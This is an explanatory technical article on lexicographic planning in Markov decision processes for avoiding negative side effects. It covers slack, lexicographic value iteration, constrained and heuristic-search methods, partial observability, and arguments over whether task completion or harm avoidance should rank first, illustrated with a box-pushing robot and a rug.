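# Lexicographic planning for side effects: ranking task completion and harm avoidance

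## Side effects, planning and ranked objectives

Lexicographic planning chooses an agent's actions when the agent has several objectives and one matters more than the rest. The planner compares plans on the top objective first and uses the next objective only to choose among plans that are good enough on the first, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Artificial intelligence researchers have applied this method to the safety problem of agents that do their tasks well but cause damage nobody thought to mention in the task description. They give the task and the damage separate rewards and rank them. They disagree about which should rank first and how much of it the agent may give up to improve the other, and some prefer not to rank them at all.

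### The planning model

Most of this work models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set S of possible states of the world and a set A of actions. Its transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Its reward function R(s, a) gives the reward the agent receives for taking a in s; penalties, such as those for time taken, are negative rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is worth about 60 per cent of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

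A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, so the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent may land. The action value Q is the same quantity with the first move left open. The agent takes some action a in s, whether or not π would have picked it, and follows π afterwards:

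Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Q lets the planner choose among single actions instead of whole policies. Once the planner has computed the best achievable value of every state, it only needs to take an action with the highest Q in each state.

All of this assumes one reward function. An agent with two objectives has two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, so each policy has two values, V₁ and V₂. One policy may have a higher V₁ but a lower V₂ than another, and the MDP alone does not determine which policy the agent should follow.

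### What counts as a negative side effect

The standard example comes from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022). A robot has to push a box from one spot to another as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything that affects speed, but the designer overlooked a rug. The robot works correctly and follows a policy that is optimal for its model. It finishes the task as fast as possible, but it pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

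A negative side effect is an undesired effect of the agent's actions that its task model leaves out. It can occur even when the designer gave the agent the right goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) cites self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars were right to avoid obstacles, but they lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on.

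To plan around a side effect, the agent needs a number for how bad it is. This penalty supplies the second reward function. In the box-pushing experiments of the 2022 paper, the penalty is 10 for pushing the box over one kind of surface and 5 for another, and the formal definition lets the penalty vary with how much the user is willing to tolerate. The paper's planning method deals with effects that appear immediately after an action. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes this restriction in its definition of a side effect. The restriction is convenient because, if harm follows directly from taking action a in state s, the penalty has the same form as an ordinary reward, and the formulas for V and Q apply to it unchanged.

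Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect as avoidable if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. A robot can avoid dirtying a rug in the middle of a room, but not one that fills the only corridor from wall to wall. The 2020 survey gives a larger-scale example of an unavoidable side effect, in which a car splashes pedestrians because every road to its destination has puddles. The definition sets no limit on the extra time or effort that avoidance may take. A side effect still counts as avoidable if the robot could escape it only by taking ten times as long, though the rug's owner might well prefer a little dirt to the delay.

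That remark depends on a distinction between task completion, which is whether the box arrives, and task reward, which measures how quickly or cheaply it arrives. A planner can require completion without maximizing reward. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) shows this for symbolic planning, where a plan is by definition a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. In one of its examples, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, after which animals cannot enter that square. Driving straight there cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three of the places they might want to reach. Stopping to clean some of the squares cuts them off from only one. The planner chooses the second plan despite the extra work, because it penalizes only side effects. The task comes first for this planner in the sense that it must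 be completed, but not in the sense that it must be completed quickly.

### Three routes for one box

In an invented example, the robot can deliver the box by three routes. Route A goes straight over the rug, takes 10 steps and incurs a total penalty of 10. Route B crosses a slightly narrower part of the rug, takes 12 steps and incurs a penalty of 8. Route C goes round the rug, takes 16 steps and incurs no penalty. Fewer steps and lower penalties are better, there is no discounting, and the robot must commit to one route.

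A lexicographic order ranks policies by the first objective, uses the second only to break ties on the first, and uses a third only to break ties on both. Slack relaxes this order. It is the largest loss on the first objective that the planner may accept to do better on the second. With slack δ, the planner considers every policy whose value on the first objective is within δ of the best achievable, and chooses among them by the second objective.

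Task-first ordering ranks task reward (here, few steps) above the side-effect penalty, and harm-first ordering does the reverse.

| Ordering | Slack on the first objective | Routes still in the running | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | 0 steps | A | A |
| Task-first | 2 steps | A, B | B |
| Task-first | 6 steps | A, B, C | C |
| Harm-first | 0 penalty points | C | C |

So a task-first planner with enough slack makes the same choice as a harm-first planner with none. The reverse is also true. With a slack of 8 penalty points, the harm-first planner takes B, the faster of the two routes still eligible, and with a slack of 10 it takes A.

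The two orderings can lead to different routes when the surroundings change and the slack stays the same. If furniture blocks the way round the rug, so that route C now takes 40 steps, the harm-first planner with no slack still takes C. The task-first planner with 6 steps of slack now takes B, because 40 steps is far outside its allowance. Slack therefore limits delay in the task-first planner and avoidable harm in the harm-first planner, while the other quantity can vary.

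If route C disappears entirely, the agent cannot deliver the box without causing the side effect, and the distinction between completion and reward affects what it does. A harm-first planner that ranks the penalty above everything will leave the box where it is, because standing still incurs no penalty. A planner that treats delivery as a condition, and ranks the penalty only above speed, will take route B. Refusing to act can be a deliberate design choice. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an earlier method, due to Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent stops operating once it finds that side effects are unavoidable.

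### Thresholds, weights and constraints

Like slack, a threshold can let a lower objective have some influence. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) sets a level of the first objective above which further improvement no longer counts. Its example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, and since it cannot bear to lose either, it never moves and starves. The paper's remedy ranks eating first but counts food only up to the amount that keeps the animal alive. All policies that reach this amount then tie, and the best of them is the one with the fewest stolen plates.

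A threshold is an absolute level, while slack is a distance from the best the agent can do. In the three-route example, a threshold at 12 steps and a slack of 2 steps both select route B. In a larger building where the fastest route takes 20 steps, a slack of 2 admits routes of up to 22. No route there meets the threshold of 12, so routes of different lengths never tie and the planner takes the fastest.

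A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results into a single reward, rather than ranking the objectives. Any ordinary MDP method can then maximise that reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) combines task reward and an impact penalty in this way, with a scaling parameter β to balance them. In one of its examples, the balance should lead an agent in a hurry to walk round a vase, because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few moments saved. In the other, an agent that has to make an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Suppose each of the three routes is scored as steps plus w times the penalty, with lower scores better. Route A is best for any w below 0.6, and C is best for any w above 0.6. B is not best at any weight, although a task-first planner picks it with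 any slack from 2 steps up to just under 6.

A constrained MDP maximises one objective while keeping the expected values of the others within set bounds. If the robot must minimise steps with a penalty of at most 8, it takes route B. With a penalty of at most 0, it takes C. Harm-first ordering with slack gives the same results in this example because the lowest achievable penalty is zero. The two methods differ when side effects are unavoidable. If only A and B are open and delivery is required, no route satisfies a bound of 5, so the constrained problem has no solution. A harm-first planner still returns the least harmful route.

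### With no slack, the second objective only breaks ties

Much of the dispute over ranking arises because, under a strict order with no slack, the second objective affects only the choice among policies that are exactly equal on the first. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe the lower objective as a tie-breaker, and Gabor and colleagues had already observed that a subordinate criterion is useful only if the main problem has several optimal solutions.

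If route B took 10 steps instead of 12, it would tie with A, and the robot would take B for its lower penalty. If B averaged 10.1 steps, the robot would take A, even if B's penalty were zero and A's were a million. Likewise, when harm avoidance is ranked first, the robot takes the 16-step route C over a 10-step route with a penalty of 0.1, and would still do so if C took 1,600 steps. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the general assumption that an infinitesimal gain on the first objective is preferable to a large gain on the second.

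How much this matters depends on how often ties occur, which differs somewhat between the two orderings. A harm penalty can't fall below zero, and where harm is avoidable many policies may reach zero, so the planner can choose among them by task reward. *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* (Shan and Englot, 2019) presents a robot planner designed for ranked costs of this kind, where the higher-ranked cost is zero along some stretches of a path. Travel time has no such floor. Ties are common on an open grid, where many shortest paths have equal length, but they will be rare when times are measured in fractions of a second, and harm will then have almost no effect on which plan a strict task-first planner selects. Slack is therefore nearly essential for task-first planning and more optional for harm-first planning.

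Both orderings are in current use. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first, and *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) keeps that order for groups of agents whose tasks are independent but whose actions can jointly cause harm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which addresses AI safety, puts safety first in a small example grid where the best policy gives up a high reward to stay safe. The two camps do not always consider the same kinds of harm. The 2022 paper covers only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and in their 2020 survey Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the task-first method is unsuitable for safety-critical ones.

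### Where the method came from

Researchers used ranked objectives in sequential planning well before they applied them to side effects. Dynamic programming, the standard technique for multi-stage decisions, originally required a numerical objective. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaced the number with a preference relation, which ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. It gave conditions under which the stage-by-stage procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Lexicographic orders are one kind of preference relation. Mitten's model covered a finite number of stages, and *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975) extended the approach to infinite horizons for both deterministic and stochastic problems.

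Gabor and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from experience, and noted that Asimov's laws of robotics have the same ranked form. Mouaddib (2004), in *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning*, treated path planning as an MDP whose value has several dimensions, for cases where a single numerical measure is hard to obtain. Wray and colleagues describe his ordering as strictly lexicographic. In a paper written with Mouaddib, they added slack, allowed the order of the objectives to change between states, and introduced an algorithm called lexicographic value iteration. They tested it on cars that share the driving with a person, and did not consider unmodelled harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used this model with a single order and ranked a learned side-effect penalty second.

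## How a planner solves ranked objectives with slack

Wray and colleagues' lexicographic value iteration solves a problem with ranked rewards as a sequence of ordinary MDPs, each with fewer actions to choose from than the one before. The algorithm guarantees that the loss on a higher objective stays within the slack, but in doing so it can rule out plans that the designer meant to allow.

### Lexicographic value iteration

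Value iteration is the classical method for solving an MDP with one reward. The planner starts with a guess for the value of every state, usually zero, and improves it in repeated passes. In each pass, it replaces V(s) with the highest Q(s, a) over the actions in s, computing Q from the previous pass's values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.95, about 90 passes cut the error to a hundredth. The planner stops when the values barely change between passes.

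With rewards R₁ to Rₖ in one fixed order, Wray and colleagues run this procedure once per reward. At the start every action is available in every state, so A₁(s) = A. For objective i, the planner then does three things:

1. It runs value iteration with reward Rᵢ, using only the actions that are still available:

   Vᵢ(s) = max Qᵢ(s, a) over all a in Aᵢ(s)

   Here Qᵢ is the action value Q computed from Rᵢ and Vᵢ.

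2. In each state it keeps the actions that come within an allowance ηᵢ of the best and discards the others:

   Aᵢ₊₁(s) = { a in Aᵢ(s) : Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ }

3. It moves on to objective i + 1 with the smaller action sets.

After the last objective, the policy takes the action with the highest Qₖ in each state. The planner has to finish one objective before it starts the next, because the final values of Vᵢ and Qᵢ determine which actions remain. The best remaining action for an objective always passes that objective's test, so every state keeps at least one action and the algorithm always returns a policy.

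The box-pushing robot from the three-route example illustrates the procedure. Suppose the routes split at a fork, the robot cannot turn back or stand still, each step has a cost of 1, and γ is 0.95. A route of n steps then has a discounted cost of (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05. Suppose also that the rug begins at the fork, so the whole penalty falls on the first step and is not discounted.

| Route | Steps | Discounted cost | Loss compared with A | Penalty |
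|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.03 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 9.19 | 1.17 | 8 |
| C | 16 | 11.20 | 3.17 | 0 |

In a task-first ordering, the planner computes the step costs first. With η = 0, it keeps only the turn towards A. With η = 1.2, it keeps A and B, then chooses B because its penalty is lower. With η = 3.2, it keeps all three, and the robot takes C. Everywhere else there is only one way forward, so the planner discards nothing.

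### Why the total loss stays within the slack

The allowance η applies to a single action, whereas the slack δ is the total loss the designer will accept. They differ because the planner tests each action with Q₁(s, a), which is the value of taking a now and then acting optimally on the first objective. The robot may instead give up another η at each later step.

Let V₁ be the best values for the first objective and V₁^π the values that the final policy π actually achieves. The action π(s) has passed the test, so it falls short of V₁(s) by at most η. Any further loss comes from the states that follow, discounted by γ:

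V₁(s) − V₁^π(s) ≤ η + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [V₁(s′) − V₁^π(s′)]

The bracket on the right is the same kind of gap as the one on the left, one step later, so the same inequality applies to it. Substituting again and again gives

V₁(s) − V₁^π(s) ≤ η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ)

If the planner sets η = (1 − γ)δ, the right-hand side equals δ. Wray and colleagues prove this for every state and every objective in the order. The rule gives each action a twentieth of the slack when γ = 0.95 and a hundredth when γ = 0.99.

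The planner computes V₂ over only the actions that remain after the first objective, so δ₂ limits the loss relative to the best value those actions can achieve. The best value without any ranking may be much higher. The same applies to each lower-ranked objective, whose slack is measured over the actions left by all the objectives above it.

### Running times

Wray and colleagues timed the algorithm on road maps from ten American cities. A car had to choose roads and decide when to drive itself, with travel time and driver fatigue as the costs and a slack of 10 seconds on travel time. They compared the algorithm with ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum of the same costs. The ranking of time and fatigue depended on whether the driver was tired, so the tests did not separately measure performance under a single fixed ranking.

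| City | States | Weighted sum (s) | Lexicographic, CPU (s) | Lexicographic, GPU (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

Ranking the objectives took between 2.1 and 2.5 times as long as the weighted sum in six of the ten cities, close to the doubling one would expect from running value iteration twice, once for each objective. It took 4.4 times as long in Austin, but only about a tenth longer in San Francisco, Boston and New York, the three slowest maps. The number of states predicts running time poorly for both methods, since San Francisco took far longer than the slightly larger map of Los Angeles.

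The experiments ran on a laptop with a 2.2 GHz Intel processor, 8 GB of memory and an Nvidia GTX 870M graphics card, so the absolute times reflect 2015 hardware. The graphics card cut the New York run from four and a half hours to under nine minutes, because value iteration can update many states at once. It gave no advantage on the smallest map.

Under a single fixed order, V₁ does not depend on the slack δ₁, so a designer trying several amounts of slack can keep the results of the first round and repeat only the later ones. Changing the weights in a weighted sum changes the reward itself, so the planner generally has to solve the problem again.

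### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the rug's owner would accept route C. It is 3.17 worse than A, so the designer sets the slack at 3.2. The guarantee then requires a per-action allowance of η = 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16. At the fork, the turn towards C loses 3.17 in a single action, about twenty times the allowance, so the planner discards it. It also discards B and drives over the rug, although both detours are within the slack.

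To keep C, the planner would need an η of at least 3.17, and hence a slack of about 63. But no policy in this problem can cost more than 20, which is the discounted cost of taking steps for ever. A slack of 20 already permits any total loss whatever, and the algorithm still refuses a detour of six steps. Even a detour of one step, for a route of 11 steps instead of 10, would need a slack of about 12, which is more than the whole cost of route A. (All of these figures are calculations for the invented routes, not results from the literature.)

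The trouble arises because the bound allows for a loss of η at every step forever, while the robot on route C takes its entire loss at the fork. The method therefore does worst on problems where one decision commits the agent to a long detour. Many side effects are like this, since a robot usually avoids a room, a corridor or a flower bed by choosing another route.

Wray and colleagues describe the bound as a worst-case guarantee and note that users can relax it in practice. The simplest relaxation is to give each action the full slack, η = 3.2. The planner then keeps route C, but the guaranteed limit on the total loss rises to 3.2/0.05 = 64, which is uninformative because costs in this problem never exceed 20.

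This becomes a problem if the robot can also stand still. When the goal is d steps away, waiting for one step reduces the robot's task value by 0.95ᵈ, which is always less than 1, so with η = 3.2 waiting passes the test in every state. Waiting also dirties nothing. If route C is open, waiting forever and taking C both have a penalty of zero, and the two objectives don't break the tie. If C is blocked, waiting has a lower penalty than A or B, so the robot never delivers the box. A task-first planner with a large allowance per action can therefore abandon its task, just as a harm-first planner does when every route causes harm.

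The strict rule does not always prevent this either. If the box has to travel 36 steps, never delivering it costs only 3.16 more than delivering it by the shortest route, because discounting makes reaching a distant goal worth little. That difference is within a slack of 3.2, and the loss from each waiting action is within η = 0.16. A designer can't rely on a discounted step cost to ensure completion when completion matters in its own right.

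### Slack over the whole policy

The alternative is to apply the slack once, to complete policies, as in the original three-route example. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal definition. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected total reward that policy π collects on objective i, and let Π₀ be the set of all policies. Each objective then reduces the set:

Πᵢ₊₁ = { π in Πᵢ : max Jᵢ(π′) over π′ in Πᵢ, minus Jᵢ(π), is at most εᵢ }

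Here εᵢ serves as the slack. Under this definition, route C passes at a slack of 3.2 because its total loss is 3.17 and the step at which the loss occurs does not matter.

The definition doesn't provide a way to find the best policy, and even a small MDP has far too many policies to list. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) took up this problem in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, published the same year as the original algorithm. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) describe the results in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, a paper on stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. By their account, Pineda and colleagues showed that a planner that restricts actions state by state can return a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one the slack allows.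 Li and Sun (2017) make the same criticism in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, but say the original algorithm works well in practice.

"Arbitrarily worse" is consistent with the guarantee of Wray and colleagues because the guarantee limits how much the agent loses on the higher objective, not how much harm remains that the agent could have avoided within the slack. At the fork, the strict rule selects A, with a penalty of 10, when C was available with a penalty of 0. The rule would select A however high its penalty was, so the shortfall has no upper limit.

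Pineda and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the ranking into a series of constrained problems. The planner first minimises cost 1 without limits and records the minimum, V₁*. It then minimises cost 2 among all policies whose cost 1 is at most V₁* + δ₁, and records that minimum as V₂*. If there is a third objective, it minimises cost 3 subject to the same limit on cost 1 and a limit of V₂* + δ₂ on cost 2, and so on. Each problem has a solution because the policy from the previous round already satisfies all the limits.

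A linear program can solve each of these problems. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. One set of equations requires the agent to leave each ordinary state as often as it enters it, and further equations fix the start and the goal. The expected value of cost i is the sum of x(s, a) Cᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, so a limit on it adds one linear inequality. In each state, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its x(s, a).

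Miura and colleagues apply this scheme to problems without discounting, in which the agent incurs costs until it reaches a goal. They assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal, and that any policy that might fail to reach it has an infinite expected cost on the top objective. No finite slack permits an infinite cost, so every optimal policy under the ranking must reach the goal, which also rules out the robot that waits forever. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any number of objectives.

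The proof assumes that never reaching the goal has infinite cost under the top objective only. Step counts satisfy this assumption because a robot that never arrives keeps adding steps, but a harm penalty usually does not, because standing still incurs no penalty. The proof therefore covers a task-first ordering but not a harm-first one, unless the designer adds delivery as a separate condition.

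Without slack, a planner can discard suboptimal actions state by state without ruling out any optimal behavior, because a policy is optimal on the first objective exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state it can reach. Li and Sun give an exact algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the last step, and at each step it goes through the objectives in order and keeps only the actions that tie for best. Their proof relies on exact ties and does not extend to slack.

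### Policies that leave the choice to chance

The linear program may return a policy that picks its actions at random, and such a policy can be better than any deterministic one. Miura and colleagues show this with two paths to a goal. Path A has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, while path B has a cost of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3, a deterministic policy can only take path A, so its second cost is 1. A policy that takes path B with probability 0.3 uses all the slack and lowers the expected second cost to 0.7.

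The same thing happens in the rug example. With steps again undiscounted and a slack of 2, a robot that must settle on one route takes B, at 12 steps and a penalty of 8. Taking A two-thirds of the time and C the rest also averages 12 steps, but the average penalty falls to 6.7. Whatever the slack, mixing A and C does at least as well as B, so a robot that can mix routes never needs B.

This may not be an improvement for the owner. The robot drives over the widest part of the rug on two deliveries out of three, and on the third it takes 16 steps, 6 more than the fastest route and well beyond the slack. Both limits hold only on average. An owner who wants every delivery to respect them has to ask for a deterministic policy, one that leaves nothing to chance. Miura and colleagues accept that such policies can be useful when people need to interpret what the agent does, but they are harder to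 compute. A linear program can be solved in polynomial time, whereas Pineda and colleagues found that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

Experiments suggest that slack per action does less damage in ordinary problems than the theory permits. Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on a search-and-rescue task, a racing car and a hybrid vehicle. They set the action-by-action planner's allowance η equal to the other planner's total slack δ. They did not apply the factor (1 − γ), which would be zero without discounting, so they tested the relaxed form of the algorithm, which lacks the guarantee.

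In the rescue task, rescue time and fuel use jumped as η increased, while the policies with slack over the whole plan traded one for the other gradually. The racing car had three ranked costs: time, changes of velocity, and a penalty for entering unsafe places. On one track, the action-by-action planner never gave up time to reduce the other two costs, yet they were close to the optimal planner's. On the other two tracks, the values were similar but fluctuated more.

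With three objectives, adding slack to the first can also worsen the result for the third. If time is ranked first, smoothness second and safety third, extra slack on time may allow a smoother drive. The planner then holds the route to a stricter limit on smoothness, which leaves less room to avoid unsafe places. A designer who ranks harm third therefore can't assume that loosening the first objective will reduce harm.

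### Searching only the relevant states

The linear program has variables for every state, including those no sensible plan would visit. Miura and colleagues replace it with heuristic search, which starts from the initial state and adds states as needed. The planner treats the states at the edge of the explored region as temporary goals and estimates the remaining cost from each. It solves the small linear program for this region, expands the edge states that the current plan can reach, and repeats until the plan no longer leads to unexplored states. If the estimates never exceed the true costs, the result is optimal.

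They also use the first round to get better estimates for the constrained rounds that follow. The top objective has no constraints above it, so a standard single-objective solver can handle it. While that solver runs, it can maintain lower bounds on all the other costs, and these bounds serve as the estimates. The racing results with a slack of 0.1 on each of the higher costs show how much this helps. The last column gives the times when LAO*, one such solver, handles the first round.

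| Track | States | Full linear program (s) | Heuristic search (s) | Search after LAO* (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 74,636 | 361.8 | 22.6 | 26.4 |
| sym | 61,862 | 57.9 | 378.7 | 45.2 |
| track1 | 14,270 | 54.2 | 160.0 | 53.0 |

Heuristic search saves time when the plan needs only a small part of the state space. It generated about a twentieth of the states on the blank track but more than half on track1, where solving a new linear program after each expansion cancelled out the benefit. The advantage of search was clearest on the larger rescue problems, some with around 88 million states. The full linear program solved none of them within an hour of processor time and 2 GB of memory. In one set of 30, the three versions of heuristic search each solved between 26 and 28, and the fastest took a little over two minutes on average.

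### When the agent cannot see the state

The methods so far assume the agent knows which state it is in. Wray and Zilberstein (2015) drop that assumption in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent gets only noisy observations, which it uses to maintain a belief, a probability for each possible state. In their driving example, the car's sensor is right 75 per cent of the time about whether the driver is tired. A cleaning robot would be in a similar position if it could not tell from a blurred camera image whether it was facing a rug or bare floor.

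The agent now chooses actions according to its belief, so the planner prunes actions for each belief instead of each state. The proof of the slack bound is almost unchanged, and η = (1 − γ)δ again keeps the total loss within δ. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and exact value iteration over them is feasible only for very small problems. Wray and Zilberstein therefore also give a version that computes values at a finite sample of beliefs.

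The sample introduces an error of its own, and the planner has to subtract it from the allowance:

η = max { 0, (1 − γ)δ − D (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) }

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, and D is the distance from the worst-covered belief to its nearest sample. When D is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one, but the allowance shrinks quickly as D grows. With γ = 0.95, a slack of 3.2 and rewards that range over one unit, the allowance reaches zero at D = 0.008. If the planner is uncertain only about one yes-or-no question, it would need a sample about every 0.8 percentage points of probability to have any allowance. With a coarser sample, the harm objective only breaks ties between plans, which Wray and Zilberstein say are highly unlikely in a POMDP.

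They tested the sampled version on maps of the same ten cities, with about 2.5 sampled beliefs per state. For Austin, with 92 states, ten rounds of updates took 14.8 seconds on the processor, while 500 rounds took 3.8 seconds on the graphics card. Per round, the graphics card was 195 to 585 times faster across the eight cities where they ran both. Part of that difference may come from the two programs storing their data differently. Boston, the largest map, with 2,228 states, took 40 minutes on the graphics card.

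### When only the worst step counts

All of these algorithms add up costs over time. A total works for dirt on a rug, but for some harms the worst single event matters more. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) adapts lexicographic value iteration to objectives based on the worst event. The planner can first minimise the expected cost of the worst step, then use a sum, such as distance, to choose among the remaining plans.

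Ordinary value iteration fails here because the expected maximum cost can differ from the maximum of the expected costs. Suppose a robot takes a step with a cost of 5, then a step with a cost of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The higher of the two costs is equally likely to be 5 or 10, so its expected value is 7.5. A planner that used only the second step's expected cost, which is also 5, would calculate 5 instead.

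Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding the worst cost so far, λ, to the description of the state. When the robot takes a step with cost c, λ becomes the larger of λ and c, and at the goal the final cost is simply λ:

J(s, λ) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′, max{λ, c(s, a, s′)})

The planner can again compute values step by step, because λ contains everything it needs to know about the past.

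Under the new objective, the robot may again never reach the goal. Once it has taken a step that costs 20, further steps that cost 20 or less don't raise the maximum. If every route to the goal includes a step that costs 30, the robot does better by circling forever. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a deadline of H steps and a very large cost for missing it. The planner must then also track the number of steps left, which makes the problem larger. In their grid, with possible step costs of 20, 30 and 90 and a deadline of 200 steps, each cell becomes about 800 planning states.

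In that grid, two gateways connect the left side to the right, one with a cost of 90 and the other with a cost of 30. When the robot moves from an open cell, it slips to each unintended neighbour with probability 0.1. The planner sent it through the lower-cost gateway. It did so again in a second test, where the robot also had to visit certain cells in order and avoid another, and total cost was the lower-ranked objective.

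For lower objectives, the planner keeps actions within a tolerance ε of the best at each step, as the original algorithm does with η. Later losses are not discounted, so losses could total up to 200ε by the deadline.

The recorded path in the first test also shows that a worst-step objective ignores repeated penalties. The robot slipped back and forth around the gateway and entered it five times, but its final penalty was the same as for entering once. This is reasonable if the penalty represents the tightest squeeze past an obstacle. If a robot dirties a rug each time it crosses, a designer would do better to add up the penalties.

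## The case for putting the task first

Lexicographic value iteration works with either objective ranked first, so the order must depend on what the user needs. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein argue that the task should come first, at least when the user could tolerate the harm.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) considers a system that is already in use when someone notices a harmful side effect. Its developers have tested its model for the most important behavior, which for a self-driving car includes yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. Rewriting the reward function to cover the side effect might break the parts that work, and the developers would probably have to take the system out of service until they had tested it again. Adding a separate, lower-ranked reward for the side effect leaves the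 tested model unchanged.

They give three reasons for ranking the task first. First, the user cares more about the task, and may put up with some dirt on the rug if avoiding it would make the delivery take ten times as long. Second, task reward and side-effect penalty may have different units, such as minutes of pushing and the cost of cleaning, and a ranking doesn't require converting one into the other. Third, a weighted sum needs careful tuning and, as Saisubramanian and colleagues added in 2022, may give no guarantee about the task. With a ranking, the user knows in advance how much task performance the agent may lose, because the slack sets that limit.

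Some of these arguments support ranking in general. A harm-first planner doesn't have to convert minutes into cleaning bills either, and its slack provides a similar guarantee about harm. The case for putting the task first therefore depends on the claim that the user most wants to limit lost task performance.

The agent has a reliable model of its task but must learn the penalty from limited feedback, which gives some support for putting the task first. The bound on task loss depends only on the task reward, so it holds even if the agent has learned the penalty badly. A harm-first planner with no slack lacks this protection. If it wrongly learns that bare floor is harmful, it may take a very long detour or refuse to move.

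### Which harms the argument covers

Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the argument to side effects that are not safety-critical and do not prevent the agent from completing its task. They also assume that a given action in a given state either always causes the harm or never does. This assumption is mostly for simplicity, since an expected penalty can represent harm that occurs only some of the time. The exclusion of safety-critical harm matters much more. They write that the order may have to change for such harm, because people will expect the agent to put safety above task performance.

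People can still disagree about which side effects are tolerable. In the driving tests, splashing a pedestrian counts as a severe side effect, but avoiding it ranks below minimizing the cost of the journey, and the pedestrian might not consider the splash tolerable.

### The augmented model

The agent begins with an ordinary MDP for its task, M̃ = ⟨S̃, Ã, T̃, R̃⟩. Saisubramanian and colleagues extend it to a lexicographic MDP, which they call the augmented MDP:

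M = ⟨S, A, T, R, o, δ⟩

- S, A and T are the states, actions and transition function of M̃, unchanged.
- R = [R₁, R₂] contains the original task reward, R₁ = R̃, and the side-effect penalty, R₂ = R_N.
- o is the order of the objectives, with the task above the side effect.
- δ ≥ 0 is the slack on the task.

The agent gathers data about the penalty from people or by exploring, learns to predict R_N for situations it has no data on, and plans again with the augmented model. This approach assumes that the best policy for the task in M̃ is also the best in the real world, and that the harm depends on features the agent's states already include, such as its location or the type of surface under the box.

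The definition includes slack because there is often no policy that is optimal for the task and also avoids harm.

### Estimating the slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid the side effect altogether:

1. Solve the original MDP for the task and record the best value from the start state, V*(s₀).
2. Disable every action in each state where it causes the side effect.
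3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions. If no solution exists, return δ = ∞.
4. Otherwise, record the new best value, V̂(s₀), and return δ = |V*(s₀) − V̂(s₀)|.

In the three-route example, where steps are counted without discounting, the planner first finds route A, which takes 10 steps. Disabling the actions that push the box over the rug rules out A and B. The planner then finds C, which takes 16 steps, so the slack is 6. If furniture blocks C completely, the algorithm returns infinity. A finite result is always in the units of the task, so the owner can see that keeping the rug clean takes six extra steps here.

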